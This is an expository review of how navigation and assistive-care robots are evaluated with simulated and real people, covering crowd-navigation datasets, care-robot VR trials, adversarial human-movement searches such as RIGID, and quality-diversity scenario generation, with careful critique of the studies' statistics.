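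Huang and colleagues then trained NavDP further on about 2,000 recorded runs from SONG and tested it on a four-legged robot that had to travel 7 m past people walking towards it. With one person, successes rose from 2 to 4 out of 20 trials, and with two people they rose from 1 to 2 out of 20. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the robot still failed in at least 80% of trials after the further training.

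### Learning from a real campus

A robot can also learn without simulated pedestrians, from recordings of people around a real robot. For *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) ran a robot around a university campus for 11 hours, often between classes, when 5 to 30 people were nearby. The robot followed a set path by itself, and an expert took over when necessary. Some pedestrians blocked its way on purpose, and others were looking at their phones. The researchers then trained a policy to imitate the recorded driving.

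Unlike Wang and colleagues' walking-tour videos, these recordings show how people react to a robot. But a competent driver controlled the robot, so the recordings don't show how people react to a learned policy's mistakes. In 73% of the data, the robot was just following its path.

Han and colleagues compared plain imitation with an improved version that used the same recordings. The improvements included adding a mirror image of every situation and periodically shifting the network's weights towards random values so that it could keep learning. They tested both versions in simulation and then on a real robot with four to six people around it.

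| | Success in simulation (108 episodes) | Success on the real robot (24 episodes) | Collisions per metre, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 27.8% | 38% | 0.06 |
| Ratatouille | 98.1% | 79% | 0.01 |

The policy that did better in simulation also did better in the real tests, but the simulation made it look almost perfect. The simulated pedestrians followed the reciprocal rule. To represent distracted or deliberately difficult people, Han and colleagues greatly reduced the safety margin of one moving pedestrian in three. These pedestrians passed closer to the robot but still did their share of the avoiding, unlike the phone user in the planning example, who does nothing. That difference may explain part of the drop from 98% to 79%. The simulation also lacked realistic sensor noise and delays, and the real tests used different arrangements of people.

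One collision per 100 m is a lot for a robot that makes deliveries all day, although these trials deliberately put people in its way. With Ratatouille, the robot often clipped people slightly as it turned, whereas with plain imitation it frequently drove into them head-on. In a public food court, the robot using Ratatouille still hit people occasionally, for example when someone suddenly jumped in front of it.

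Han and colleagues chose not to score the robot's distance from people, because someone walking alongside a robot may not mind being close to it. SONG gives another reason to distrust such scores. On its easy episodes, NavDP stayed at least 0.5 m from everyone for 96.9% of its steps, compared with 90.8% for the human operators, yet it hit a person in nearly half of its episodes.

### Do the usual scores match people's judgement?

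In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) checked which scores agree with people's opinions of a robot's driving. They recorded 24 runs of a real wheeled robot among people in a laboratory, with three runs in each of eight situations, such as passing in a corridor, crossing paths or turning a blind corner. The three runs used different control settings, from less to more considerate.

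Trepella and colleagues turned the recordings into animations seen from above and showed them to 70 people from Italy, Spain and France. The participants rated the robot from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people. The researchers then compared the ratings with eleven standard metrics.

| Metric | Did it track the ratings? |
|---|---|
| Average distance to the closest person | Yes |
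| Time spent very close to people ("intimate space") | Yes |
| Time spent at a polite distance ("social space") | Yes |
| Time to reach the goal | Yes, including smoothness |
| Average speed | Only foresight |
| Total amount of turning | Not smoothness, which it was expected to reflect |
| Path length | No |
| Social work | No |

The social work metric adds up the repulsive forces around the robot, as calculated with the social force model. Its failure is a reason not to use the same model both to move simulated pedestrians and to judge how considerate a robot is towards them, because a policy could do well in the simulation and on the metric and still strike people as rude.

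Using more metrics did not help either. When Trepella and colleagues sorted the runs into two groups using all eleven metrics, the groups matched those based on the ratings no better than chance (a score of −0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). The best selection of five metrics reached 0.54, but the researchers had tried all 2,047 possible combinations on only 24 runs, so some would have matched well by luck.

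A larger study had broadly similar results. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 4,402 robot journeys, most of them simulated, from 22 people, after excluding 27 others for incomplete, inconsistent or atypical answers. The ratings had almost no correlation with path efficiency (0.11, where 1 would be perfect) or the amount of turning (0.05). They correlated more strongly, and negatively, with collisions with people (−0.39) and the number of people within 0.4 m (−0.42).

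The smallest distance to a person had a linear correlation of only 0.01 across journeys, but a rank correlation of 0.40. The difference is probably because an extra half metre matters a great deal when the robot is close to a person and not at all when it is across the room.

A neural network trained on the ratings did much better, with a correlation of 0.80 on journeys held out from training. It also takes a description of the robot's task as input. For a robot fetching a fire extinguisher, it rates passing close to people as acceptable and gives slow driving a score near zero. For a robot carrying samples of a deadly virus, it penalizes high speed. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest using such a network as a reward for training robots. A policy trained this way could learn to exploit the network's errors, just as it can exploit pedestrians who always yield.

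In both studies, the raters watched from above and were in no danger. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that an animation can't convey what it is like to share a room with the robot.

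## Assistive VR Gym: care robots tested on people in virtual reality

A robot that feeds or washes people has to touch them, so it can't stay safe by keeping its distance. Early trials are also risky because the person may be unable to push the arm away. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) had eight people try out simulated care robots in virtual reality instead, using headsets. Some robots that had moderate scores with simulated people failed badly with the real participants, and the researchers traced the failures to errors in the simulated bodies.

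### The simulated patients

Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, had built the simulator in which these robots learned. It has two standard bodies, one male and one female, with average size, weight and joint limits. It can give a body one of three impairments:

- tremor, which swings the head or arm by up to 20° either way
- weakness, which reduces the strength of the joints to between 25% and 100% of normal
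- limited range of motion, which reduces how far the joints turn to between 50% and 100% of normal.

The robot earns reward for progress on its task and loses reward for things people presumably dislike, such as fast movements, spilled food, force on the wrong part of the body, and force above 10 N near the right part. The rewards for getting a fallen humanoid back on its feet had no such penalties.

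In the basic version of each task, the simulated person tries to hold still. Erickson and colleagues also trained a second policy to control the person, alongside the robot's policy and with the same reward. The simulated person learned to help, for example by turning an arm so the robot could scratch underneath it. Across five tasks, the best robot's success rose by 30.4 percentage points on average, and in bathing it rose from 24% to 81%. But each robot worked only with the partner it had trained with, so these results, like the scores of self-play pairs in Overcooked, don't show how it would do with anyone else.

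### From a motionless person to a real one

For the virtual reality study, Erickson, Gu and Kemp trained slightly modified versions of the basic policies, one for each combination of four tasks and two robots. The PR2 is a two-armed robot on wheels that stands near the person. The Jaco is a single arm, mounted on the wheelchair for every task except bathing.

Each policy trained for 50,000 trials of 20 seconds, more than 11 days of simulated time. Ten times a second, it received the robot's joint angles, the position of its tool, the force on that tool, and the position of either the person's head or their shoulder, elbow and wrist. The person's head or arm started each trial in a random position and then stayed still. Height differed only between the male and female bodies, and the angles of the waist never changed.

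The participants sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a real bed that matched the virtual one. The headset tracked the head, and two handheld controllers tracked the hands. The simulator used these measurements to adjust the virtual body's height and estimate how the rest of the body moved, including the bend of the waist and elbows. Participants knew the goal of each task, but nobody told them how to work with the robot.

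Each percentage for real people in the table comes from eight trials, one per participant. Those for simulated people come from 100.

| Task | What counts as success | PR2, simulated people | PR2, real people | Jaco, simulated people | Jaco, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | At least 75% of the food reaches the mouth | 77% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| Drinking | At least 75% of the water reaches the mouth | 59% | 75% | 32% | 0% |
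| Scratching | At least 25 scratching motions near the itch | 35% | 25% | 48% | 0% |
| Bathing | The robot wipes off at least 30% of the markers on the arm | 13% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Average | | 46% | 50% | 46% | 16% |

The PR2's average went up slightly because better results in feeding and drinking outweighed worse ones in scratching and bathing. The PR2's arm moved away from the person during bathing, and the Jaco moved behind the wheelchair during scratching. Participants gave an average rating of 1.2, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), when asked whether the robot had successfully assisted them with bathing.

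The Jaco's eight failures in scratching are unlikely to be due to chance. If its true success rate were 48%, it would fail eight times in a row only about 0.5% of the time. The PR2's eight failures in bathing could more easily be chance, because a robot with a 13% success rate would fail eight times in a row about a third of the time. However, the PR2's average reward also fell from 85 to −87, which is consistent with the arm moving the wrong way.

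### Torso height and a bent waist

The researchers had already seen the robots fail in pilot sessions with members of their laboratory. The two main causes they identified were that real people differ in height and bend at the waist.

Small differences in posture move a person's body far from where it was in the robot's training. If a person's head is 55 cm above their hips, leaning over by 10° moves the head almost 10 cm. A policy trained with only two upright torsos then receives head or shoulder positions that were not in its training, which is probably why the robot arms went in senseless directions instead of just missing by a few centimetres.

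The Jaco may have done worse than the PR2 partly because its place on the wheelchair never changed. The simulator chose a new place for the PR2 at the start of each trial, so its policy practised with the person in various positions relative to the robot. Erickson, Gu and Kemp also attribute the difference partly to where the robots stood, and partly to how their arms move. But varying the robot's position was evidently not enough for bathing, where the PR2 failed too.

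To repair the policies, the researchers varied the torso height from 50 to 70 cm for male bodies and from 44 to 64 cm for female ones. They also started each of the three waist joints at a random angle of up to 10° either way. They trained eight new policies with these variations and left the rest of the procedure unchanged.

With the same eight participants, the Jaco's average success rose from 16% to 37% and the PR2's from 50% to 55%. The Jaco improved from 0% to 62% in scratching and from 0% to 42% in drinking, but fell from 63% to 45% in feeding. The PR2 improved from 25% to 45% in scratching and stayed the same in the other tasks. Neither robot succeeded at bathing, though their average rewards rose to just below zero. The arms probably got closer to the person without wiping off enough markers.

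The reported success rates of 42% and 45% are impossible with eight trials, since each success adds 12.5 percentage points, and the researchers don't explain how they calculated them. The drop in the Jaco's feeding success therefore deserves little weight. Even the Jaco's overall improvement, from 5 successes in 32 trials to about 12, could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 by Fisher's exact test).

The participants' answers favour the revised policies more clearly. They rated the robots using these policies as more successful, more comfortable and safer (p < 0.001 for each), but these p-values are probably too low. With one average from each of the eight participants, the test could not produce a p-value below 0.008, so the researchers must have treated answers from the same person as independent. The practice trials also always used the revised policies, which gave participants a chance to get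 used to them.

### A fault that the simulated scores missed

When Erickson, Gu and Kemp tested the policies with simulated people, the original and revised versions earned similar rewards and succeeded about equally often. They give no figures for this comparison, but it is the study's most important result, because an engineer with only the simulated scores would have had no reason to prefer the revised policies or to suspect that the original ones could send an arm behind the wheelchair.

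In Habitat 3.0, by contrast, real people hid a fault that simulated partners had exposed, probably because they could work around it. Someone tidying a house can pick up a different object, but someone in a wheelchair can't do much about a robot arm that has gone behind them. Participants in Assistive VR Gym may still have compensated where they could. The PR2 did better with them than with simulated people in feeding and drinking, where they could lean towards the spoon or cup.

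Tests with real people revealed the fault, but simulated people of different heights would probably have exposed it too, if anyone had thought to vary their height. Real participants are useful because they differ in ways that nobody listed in advance. Other researchers look for cases they haven't thought of by having a computer search for human movements that make a robot fail.

When the researchers compared the simulated bodies with the participants' after the study, the original torso heights differed significantly (p < 0.001), while the revised ones did not (p = 0.29). This doesn't show that the revised bodies were a close match. The participants' torsos measured 51 to 58 cm, a much narrower range than the 44 to 70 cm used in training. For training, covering everyone who might use the robot may matter more than matching the average person. Because the researchers varied torso height and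 waist angle together, we can't tell which change helped more.

### People who need care

All eight participants were able-bodied and aged 19 to 24, and the study excluded people with cognitive or visual impairments. The absence of people who need help with eating or washing could have raised the success rates, because a person who can't lift their head can't move toward the spoon. It also means the study can't show whether Assistive Gym's versions of tremor, weakness and stiffness resemble the real conditions.

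Researchers can recruit disabled participants. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) studied shared control of an assistive robot with 24 wheelchair users aged 19 to 68, whose diagnoses included multiple sclerosis, stroke and the motor neurone disease ALS. Twenty had limited use of their arms and hands, and three had none. Those three probably couldn't have held the controllers in Assistive VR Gym, so including them would require another way to track their bodies. The 2024 study also excluded people who couldn't wear its smart glasses, which don't fit with some custom headrests.

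Participants in Assistive VR Gym also felt nothing when the robot touched them. Someone who could feel a scratching tool pressing too hard might flinch or pull away. The simulator calculated contact forces and deducted reward for high ones, but the researchers report only total rewards and success rates, so we don't know how hard the arms pressed.

The safety rating doesn't fill this gap, because participants had to imagine contact they had never felt when they rated the statement "I felt I would be safe if this were a real robot". Their ratings of safety and success rose together, so they may partly have been judging whether the robot seemed competent. A robot that scratched the right spot much too hard could still have got a good safety rating.

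### Do people treat virtual robots like real ones?

Much research on assistive robots depends on people's reactions to robots that aren't physically present. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* reviews 47 studies relating to older adults. Only 23 used a physical robot, while 13 used simulators, pictures or videos.

*Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (Howey, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reactions to a large driverless vehicle in reality and in virtual reality. Ten employees of a German forklift manufacturer stood still while the vehicle drove around them, and squeezed a trigger whenever they felt threatened. On the closest pass, they squeezed it in 75% of real trials, for an average of 3.8 seconds, and in 90% of virtual trials, for an average of 6.4 seconds. They also rated the virtual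 vehicle 0.7 points less safe on a five-point scale.

Three participants said they felt less safe in virtual reality, even though they knew the virtual vehicle couldn't hurt them. The closest pass felt worst in both the virtual and real settings. A virtual test may therefore identify the least comfortable of several designs, even if its ratings are off. The study only tentatively supports using virtual tests for care robots, because its ten participants stood still and were never touched.

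People can also behave differently even when their scores are similar. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), 28 people protected computer servers from hackers with the help of patrolling robots. Half worked in real university buildings and half in an on-screen replica. The groups didn't differ significantly in performance or trust, although 14 people per group are too few to show that they were equal.

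However, people in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room, while those at the screen tended to patrol. Walking between real rooms is tiring, and participants who did the task there reported much higher physical demands. For a safety test, this difference in movement could matter more than the scores, because where people go determines how often they meet a robot.

The equipment can also affect what people do to a robot. *Feel the Presence* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2026) used a virtual street where robots needed help, for example to press the button at a traffic light. It compared 12 people wearing gloves that simulated touch and resistance with 24 people from an earlier study who had held ordinary controllers. Both groups helped in about 97% of trials.

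But people with gloves also tapped the robot, dragged it by its flagpole or used their feet on it, and one kicked it when it didn't respond. The researchers saw only one tap from people with controllers. Five participants thought having their hands free explained the difference, so the sense of touch may not be the main reason. A test with controllers alone would have missed most of this behaviour.

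Gloves wouldn't let a patient feel a washcloth on their upper arm. *XR³* (2026) describes a system meant to let people safely feel a virtual robot's touch. A pilot study is still under way.

### Softer bodies and real patients

Simulated bodies are still crude in some recent work. *Manip4Care* (2025), a simulator for robots that move people's limbs, represents the body as rigid links that don't move by themselves. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) still uses Assistive Gym, which models limbs as cylinders and doesn't simulate cloth accurately around moving arms. These flaws are useful there because the dressing policy was trained in a different simulator. Testing it in Assistive Gym shows how well it handles unfamiliar cloth and forces before anyone tries it on a person.

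*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a bathing simulator in which the person has soft tissue and joints that give way when pushed. To set the softness, the researchers pressed a real robot arm into a medical manikin and matched the simulated forces to the measured ones. They then tested several ways of controlling the robot, with 140 runs for each. In each run, the robot had to touch, push or scrub the forearm, upper arm or abdomen.

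The most successful method, in which a language model picks from prepared movements, completed 72.9% of its runs, but only 56.4% when runs also had to stay below a safety limit on force. Another method, VoxPoser, pressed much more gently, with a median peak force of 1.5 N compared with 19.5 N for the first method. None of its completed runs broke the force limit, but it completed only 27.9% of them, mostly because it made too little progress after reaching the body. A robot can therefore keep its force low by doing little of its task, just as a robot that freezes in a crowd has few collisions.

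These rates depend on the chosen limit, which was 35% of a published pain threshold. With a limit of 20%, the first method's rate would have been 35.0%. A manikin also differs from human tissue, and the simulated person gives way when pushed but never moves by choice.

Other projects try to represent disabled people better. *RCareWorld* (2022) is a care simulator designed with occupational therapists, caregivers and people who receive care. *GRACE* (2025) predicts how far an individual user can move and adapts the robot's help accordingly, for example by moving the user's arm or asking them to move it. In simulated tasks for five users whose data it hadn't trained on, completing the task traded off against letting users do things for themselves.

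Physical stand-ins can supply some of the contact that headsets lack. *Physical Twins* (2026) proposes a device that reproduces the limits of a patient's joints, such as the shoulder, so that a robot can practise against real resistance without risk to anyone. *Beyond Heuristics* (2026) measures how much a pelvis strap gives, so that simulations of walking aids can use a measured value instead of a guess.

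Some policies trained with simulated people have since been tested on real people. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to generate simulated people, rooms and robot movements from a written description of the task. The researchers trained policies on varied versions of the simulated people, then tested the policies on a real robot that washed the backs and legs of 12 participants and scratched their forearms. Task completion was about 80%, compared with about 90% in simulation. This drop is much smaller than the Jaco's, but it can't be attributed to the varied bodies alone because the tasks, the robot and the training method were also different.

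Helping someone stand up is harder, because the robot has to support much of their body. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026), a policy trained in simulation raised the real robot's arms but didn't reliably reach the height needed to support a person. The researchers trained it further on five real demonstrations, which provided a little over six minutes of data. It then helped one participant stand. For safety, the researchers chose someone able-bodied.

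## RIGID: searching for human movements that make a robot fail

The eight people who tried care robots in virtual reality exposed a fault that the simulated scores had missed, but eight people make only a small range of movements. Their trials would probably have missed a failure that happens once in several hundred scratches, and such a failure would barely change an average score. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) presents RIGID, a method that looks for these failures by training a simulated person to cause them.

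An unrestricted search tends to find failures that don't matter. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) gives the example of an assistive arm whose user always pushes the joystick in the wrong direction. The arm will fail, but hardly anyone would use it like that.

In a factory, an unrestricted search is more useful, because engineers can move a fence or add a sensor even if a worker would have to do something strange to get hurt. A care robot can't work behind a fence, so its engineers need to know which failures a patient might plausibly cause. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) put virtual workers into simulations of six typical industrial workplaces, where they learned to provoke unsafe situations. *Simulation-based Testing for Early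 Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) describes an earlier proof of concept, in which a search algorithm chose the virtual worker's actions to maximise a measure of risk. Huck and colleagues recommend their method as a supplement to an ordinary hazard analysis.

### How RIGID works

1. He and colleagues train a simulated person and a robot together. They then freeze the simulated person and train a new robot policy to help them. This is the policy they want to test.
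2. They record 40 episodes of the two working together, about ten minutes in total. These recordings define normal movement.
3. They train an adversary, a second simulated person who gains reward when the robot does badly and loses reward for moving differently from the recordings.
4. They repeat the third step with larger and smaller penalties for unusual movement.

The penalty comes from a discriminator, a neural network that learns to distinguish the recorded movements from the adversary's. Training alternates between the discriminator and the adversary, so as the adversary's movements become more like the recorded ones, the discriminator learns to detect smaller differences.

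The adversary π looks for the movements that maximise

−R(π) − λ·D(π)

R(π) is the reward the robot earns with this person. D(π) is the discriminator's estimate of how much the person's movements differ from normal ones, and λ sets how much that difference counts. When λ is zero, the adversary moves in whatever way harms the robot's performance most, however strange the movements look. When λ is very large, the adversary copies the normal person and the robot does well.

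Nobody knows in advance which λ is right, so He and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10. The adversary often switches abruptly from one kind of movement to another as λ rises, so after each round the researchers added more values where naturalness had changed most. Testing one robot policy this way took 54 adversaries and 648 hours of processor-core time.

Each adversary is a point on a graph. The horizontal axis is naturalness, the share of the adversary's movements that the discriminator classifies as normal. The vertical axis is the robot's loss of performance, its negative reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A line through the outermost points shows the worst failure found at each level of naturalness. A larger area under this line means a more fragile policy.

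### Three movements

An example with invented numbers shows what varying λ does. Suppose a person whose arm itches can make only three movements, and that each movement's difference from normal is 1 minus its naturalness. The adversary's score for each movement is then the robot's failure minus λ times that difference.

| Movement | Naturalness | Robot failure | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
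|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: rests the arm on the chair | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unusual but plausible: reaches towards the robot | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Contorted: twists the arm behind the head | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

The adversary twists its arm when λ is 0, reaches towards the robot when λ is 1, and rests its arm when λ is 3. A search with λ fixed at 0 would never find the reaching movement, because twisting the arm does more damage.

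Yet the reach matters most. Suppose people rest their arm 990 times in 1,000, reach out 10 times and practically never twist their arm behind their head. If we treat robot failure as a probability, the robot fails about 7 times in 1,000, always because somebody reached out. A test of 20 trials would have an 87% chance of showing no failures.

The line through these three points encloses an area of 0.70. If engineers reduce the robot's failure with the reaching person from 0.7 to 0.1, the area falls to 0.40. If they instead reduce its failure with the contorted person from 1.0 to 0.8, the area still falls, to 0.63, although practically nobody benefits. The area weights every level of naturalness equally, so a smaller area does not necessarily mean fewer failures in use. He and colleagues also warn that a robot with a small area can still have isolated dangerous failures, and they recommend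 looking at the whole curve.

### Scratching an itch

He et al. applied RIGID to a version of the itch-scratching task from Assistive Gym. The person sits in a chair with a robot arm mounted on it. They have an itch in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm, and the robot has to work out which. It succeeds if it makes proper contact with the itch for 25 of the episode's 100 steps, and it loses reward for touching the person elsewhere.

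A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded almost every time with the simulated person from its training. RIGID still found many ways to make it fail at naturalness levels between 0.4 and 0.8. In some of the failures He and colleagues illustrate, the robot hits the person's head.

The RIGID paper then compares four ways of training the robot. One, from Czempin and Gleave, uses several simulated people. Another, PALM, learns to predict how the person will move.

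| Training | Simulated people in training | Area (smaller is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | One | 0.630 | 100% |
| Czempin and Gleave | Three, from different random starting points | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | Varied, with itches anywhere on the arms | 0.668 | 95% |
| Retraining on found failures | The original one, plus adversaries at a rate of 15% | 0.473 | 100% |

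He and colleagues write that the existing methods for making robots more robust improve on ordinary training, but PALM's area is larger than that of ordinary training. The comparison is weak evidence about which of the three methods is best, because their areas are close together, only one value is given for each method, and two policies from ordinary training that differed only in their random starting points also had different areas.

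Retraining made a clearer difference. The researchers picked the adversaries that did the most damage at naturalness levels between 0.2 and 0.8, and continued training the ordinary policy with them. The area shrank by a quarter and the success rate stayed at 100%. But the failures used for retraining and the test's definition of normal movement came from the same simulated person, so the retrained robot may have improved only against the kind of adversary that RIGID produces.

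The area also combines different kinds of failure, because an arm loses reward both when it never reaches the itch and when it strikes the person's head. An engineer who wants to know about injuries would have to examine the contacts separately.

### Ordinary users and an expert

To find out whether people would cause worse failures than RIGID, He and colleagues had eight novices try two of the ordinary policies in virtual reality, using the equipment from Assistive VR Gym. One of the researchers then tried to cause collisions with the robots. All the results lay below RIGID's curve on the graph, meaning that RIGID had found human movements that were similarly natural but made the robot do worse.

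The expert found one policy easier to make fail than the other. Just stretching out an arm sent that robot into an unstable spin. That policy also had the larger area, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the area predicts how a robot will perform in use. But as in the Habitat 3.0 comparison, two policies are too few to test this.

The novices were also unlikely to surprise the robot. They first watched it help the simulated person, and the researchers then asked them to make similar movements in their own way. It is therefore less impressive that none of them found anything worse than RIGID did.

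He and colleagues describe the curve as exhaustive, meaning that it encloses every failure a person could produce. Nine people are too few to establish that, and another of their experiments counts against it. When they replaced the discriminator with a different statistical measure of naturalness, the search found some failures that the original had missed. They suggest that combining several measures may work better than using one.

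In a separate study, 15 people judged whether RIGID's movements or novices' movements of similar naturalness were closer to the simulated person's. They saw no great difference. This supports using the discriminator to measure resemblance to the simulated person, but the judges did not assess whether real patients would move like that.

He and colleagues also ran two studies with five people each. One tested whether human movements that made the robot score worse also looked more dangerous. The danger score was the danger rating minus the rating for how well the robot scratched, so a robot that missed the itch could score badly even if it was harmless.

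### Searching for varied failures

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also avoid searching only for the worst case. They search for failures that differ from each other, an approach called *quality diversity*. In their simulation, a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of several bottles. The robot guesses which bottle the person wants and helps move the arm towards it.

The researchers varied how far apart the bottles were and how much the person's steering deviated from a straight line. They divided the possible combinations into a grid of 2,500 cells. A search algorithm called MAP-Elites starts with 100 random scenarios and puts each into its cell. It then repeatedly picks a stored scenario, changes it slightly and simulates the result. The algorithm keeps the new scenario if its cell is empty or if the robot takes longer than in the scenario already there.

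After 10,000 simulations with two bottles, MAP-Elites had filled 63.0% of the grid, compared with 48.4% for random sampling and 38.9% for an algorithm that looked only for the slowest robot. The resulting grid shows how much noise the robot tolerates and how close the bottles can be before it gets confused, though a filled cell doesn't necessarily contain a failure.

It also contained an unexpected failure. When one bottle stood directly behind the other, the robot could stop at the nearer one even though the person was steering almost perfectly towards the one behind. The robot's cost formula made it overconfident about any nearby bottle. At the same time, the simulated person pushed the joystick more gently as the arm approached the next point on its path, so the robot's command cancelled the person's. Removing the part of the formula that favoured nearby bottles solved the problem.

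A real person could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it would go, though this would have meant working against the robot. The failure therefore came partly from how the simulated person steered. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of their scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick, so the failures also happened outside the simulator.

In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to a longer task, in which a person labels packages while a robot stamps them. Simulating this task takes minutes, so they trained a neural network to predict the outcome and simulated only the promising scenarios in full.

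The researchers recreated four of the failures with a real Jaco arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. In one, the robot wrongly guessed which package the person would take next and headed for the same one. When it recognised the mistake, it had to go all the way back to another package. In another, the robot guessed correctly but moved its arm close to its joint limits and had to stop and plan again. The search can find both kinds of failure by using the robot's confidence in the wrong goal as one axis of the grid. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) also explains this choice.

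These reconstructions show that the failures can happen, but not how often. Bhatt and colleagues say that a study in which people moved freely would need a very large number of participants to find them. The search also exploited errors in the simulator by placing packages where the real arm could reach them but the simulated one couldn't, so the researchers corrected their model of the robot.

Both studies searched for delays rather than injuries. The method would work with other measures, such as how close the robot comes to an obstacle, but an engineer has to choose one that reflects danger.

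### Retraining and testing on real robots

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same research group, covers general-purpose robot policies that follow written instructions using camera images. The search varies object positions, the camera, lighting and colours to find scenes where a policy usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The researchers then retrained each policy on its own successes and tested the retrained policies on a physical robot.

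One policy, π0.5, succeeded in 38.0% of the test scenes that the search had found, and in 81.8% after retraining. Its success on the standard tasks fell slightly, from 98.4% to 95.6%. Zhao and colleagues then ran policies on a real Jaco arm, with 20 trials for each of two tasks, and found that the retrained one moved its gripper to the correct bowl more consistently than the others. These results are encouraging for searching and retraining in general, but the scenes contained no people.

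*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) predicts how changes in a scene, including where people stand, will affect a robot that picks up and places objects. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres reduced the robot's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing closer to the table than in training made hardly any difference. Many engineers would have expected the opposite, which is a good reason to search for failures instead of relying on intuition. But a robot can cope much more easily with a person standing near the table than with one reaching across it.

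In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), real people acted as adversaries in an attack-and-defence game against a four-legged Unitree robot, using strategies that it had not encountered in training. A policy trained with one existing method, CPO, violated the safety rules in every trial in which it attacked. The players naturally tried to defeat the robot because they wanted to win. A patient normally wants the robot to succeed, so these trials provide little evidence about the mistakes that patients would make.

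### Whose movements count as natural?

The main objection to RIGID is that it learns what counts as natural movement from a simulated person, so it inherits that person's errors. In Assistive VR Gym, the simulated people never bent at the waist, but the real ones did. A discriminator trained on such simulated people could classify leaning forward as unnatural, and RIGID would then tend to avoid one of the most ordinary ways of making the robot fail. The discriminator could also accept odd movements that only simulated people make.

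He and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that recordings of real people interacting with each other or with robots can replace the simulated ones without changing the rest of the method. They also argue that people usually take part in many care tasks in a particular way, such as holding out an arm to get dressed, and that the recordings could capture this.

This is a reasonable answer, but He and colleagues did not test it. Recordings of smooth cooperation would also leave out reactions to a robot's mistakes, such as flinching or grabbing the arm. The discriminator evaluates each moment separately, so RIGID mostly finds dangerous positions rather than dangerous sequences. But timing can matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues found that robots handling an object together with a simulated person often failed because they reacted too early or too late.

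Another way to keep an adversary plausible is to let it choose only from partners who know how to cooperate. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate many cooperative Overcooked players, then froze it. The adversary could therefore choose the partner's style of play but could not make the partner sabotage the game.

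The adversary's reward was the partner's score with a copy of itself minus the partner's score with the agent in training. A partner who scores 100 with a copy and 20 with the agent earns the adversary 80 points, while one who scores 0 with everybody earns it 0. The resulting agent cooperated better with real people than agents from five earlier methods did. But the cooperative players that the model imitated were artificial, so the objection to RIGID applies here too.

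Even real recordings need to come from people who move like the robot's intended users. If a robot will help patients with tremor, a discriminator trained only on people with steady arms would probably score shaking as unnatural and steer the search away from it.

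## Table tennis and handovers: simulated people built from recordings

He and colleagues suggested that RIGID could learn what normal movement looks like from recordings of real people. Such recordings are hard to get for people interacting with robots. Abeyruwan and colleagues explain that engineers need recordings of people with a working robot to simulate how people behave with it, but they need the simulated people to build that robot. The fitted human model in Overcooked avoided this problem because it came from people playing with each other, but that only helps if people treat a robot the way they treat another person.

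### Refitting the model in rounds

*i-Sim2Real* starts with a crude human model and then improves the model and the robot in turn. Abeyruwan and colleagues tried this with cooperative table tennis, in which a robot arm and a person keep a rally going as long as they can.

1. A player hits balls across the table while the robot does nothing. The researchers fit a human model to these shots.
2. They train a policy in simulation to return balls drawn from the model.
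3. They continue the training on the real robot for about two hours, while the player tries to keep the rally going.
4. They add the player's new shots to the recordings, refit the model and go back to step 2 with the policy from step 3.

Each player went through three rounds of simulated and real training.

The human model consists of 16 numbers. Twelve give the lowest and highest values of the ball's starting position and velocity in each of three directions, and four mark out the area where it lands. The simulator draws a ball at random from these ranges and calculates its flight from gravity and air drag, without spin. The human model has no body or paddle. Each episode ends after one return, so the simulated player never has to respond to what the robot does.

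The researchers still capture people's reactions when they refit the model. Players lobbed the ball over the net when they were on their own, but with the robot they had to reach for its returns. In the first version of the model, the highest sideways speed was at most 1.7 m/s for any player. In the second it was between 2.3 and 3.4 m/s, and the model changed much less between the second version and the third.

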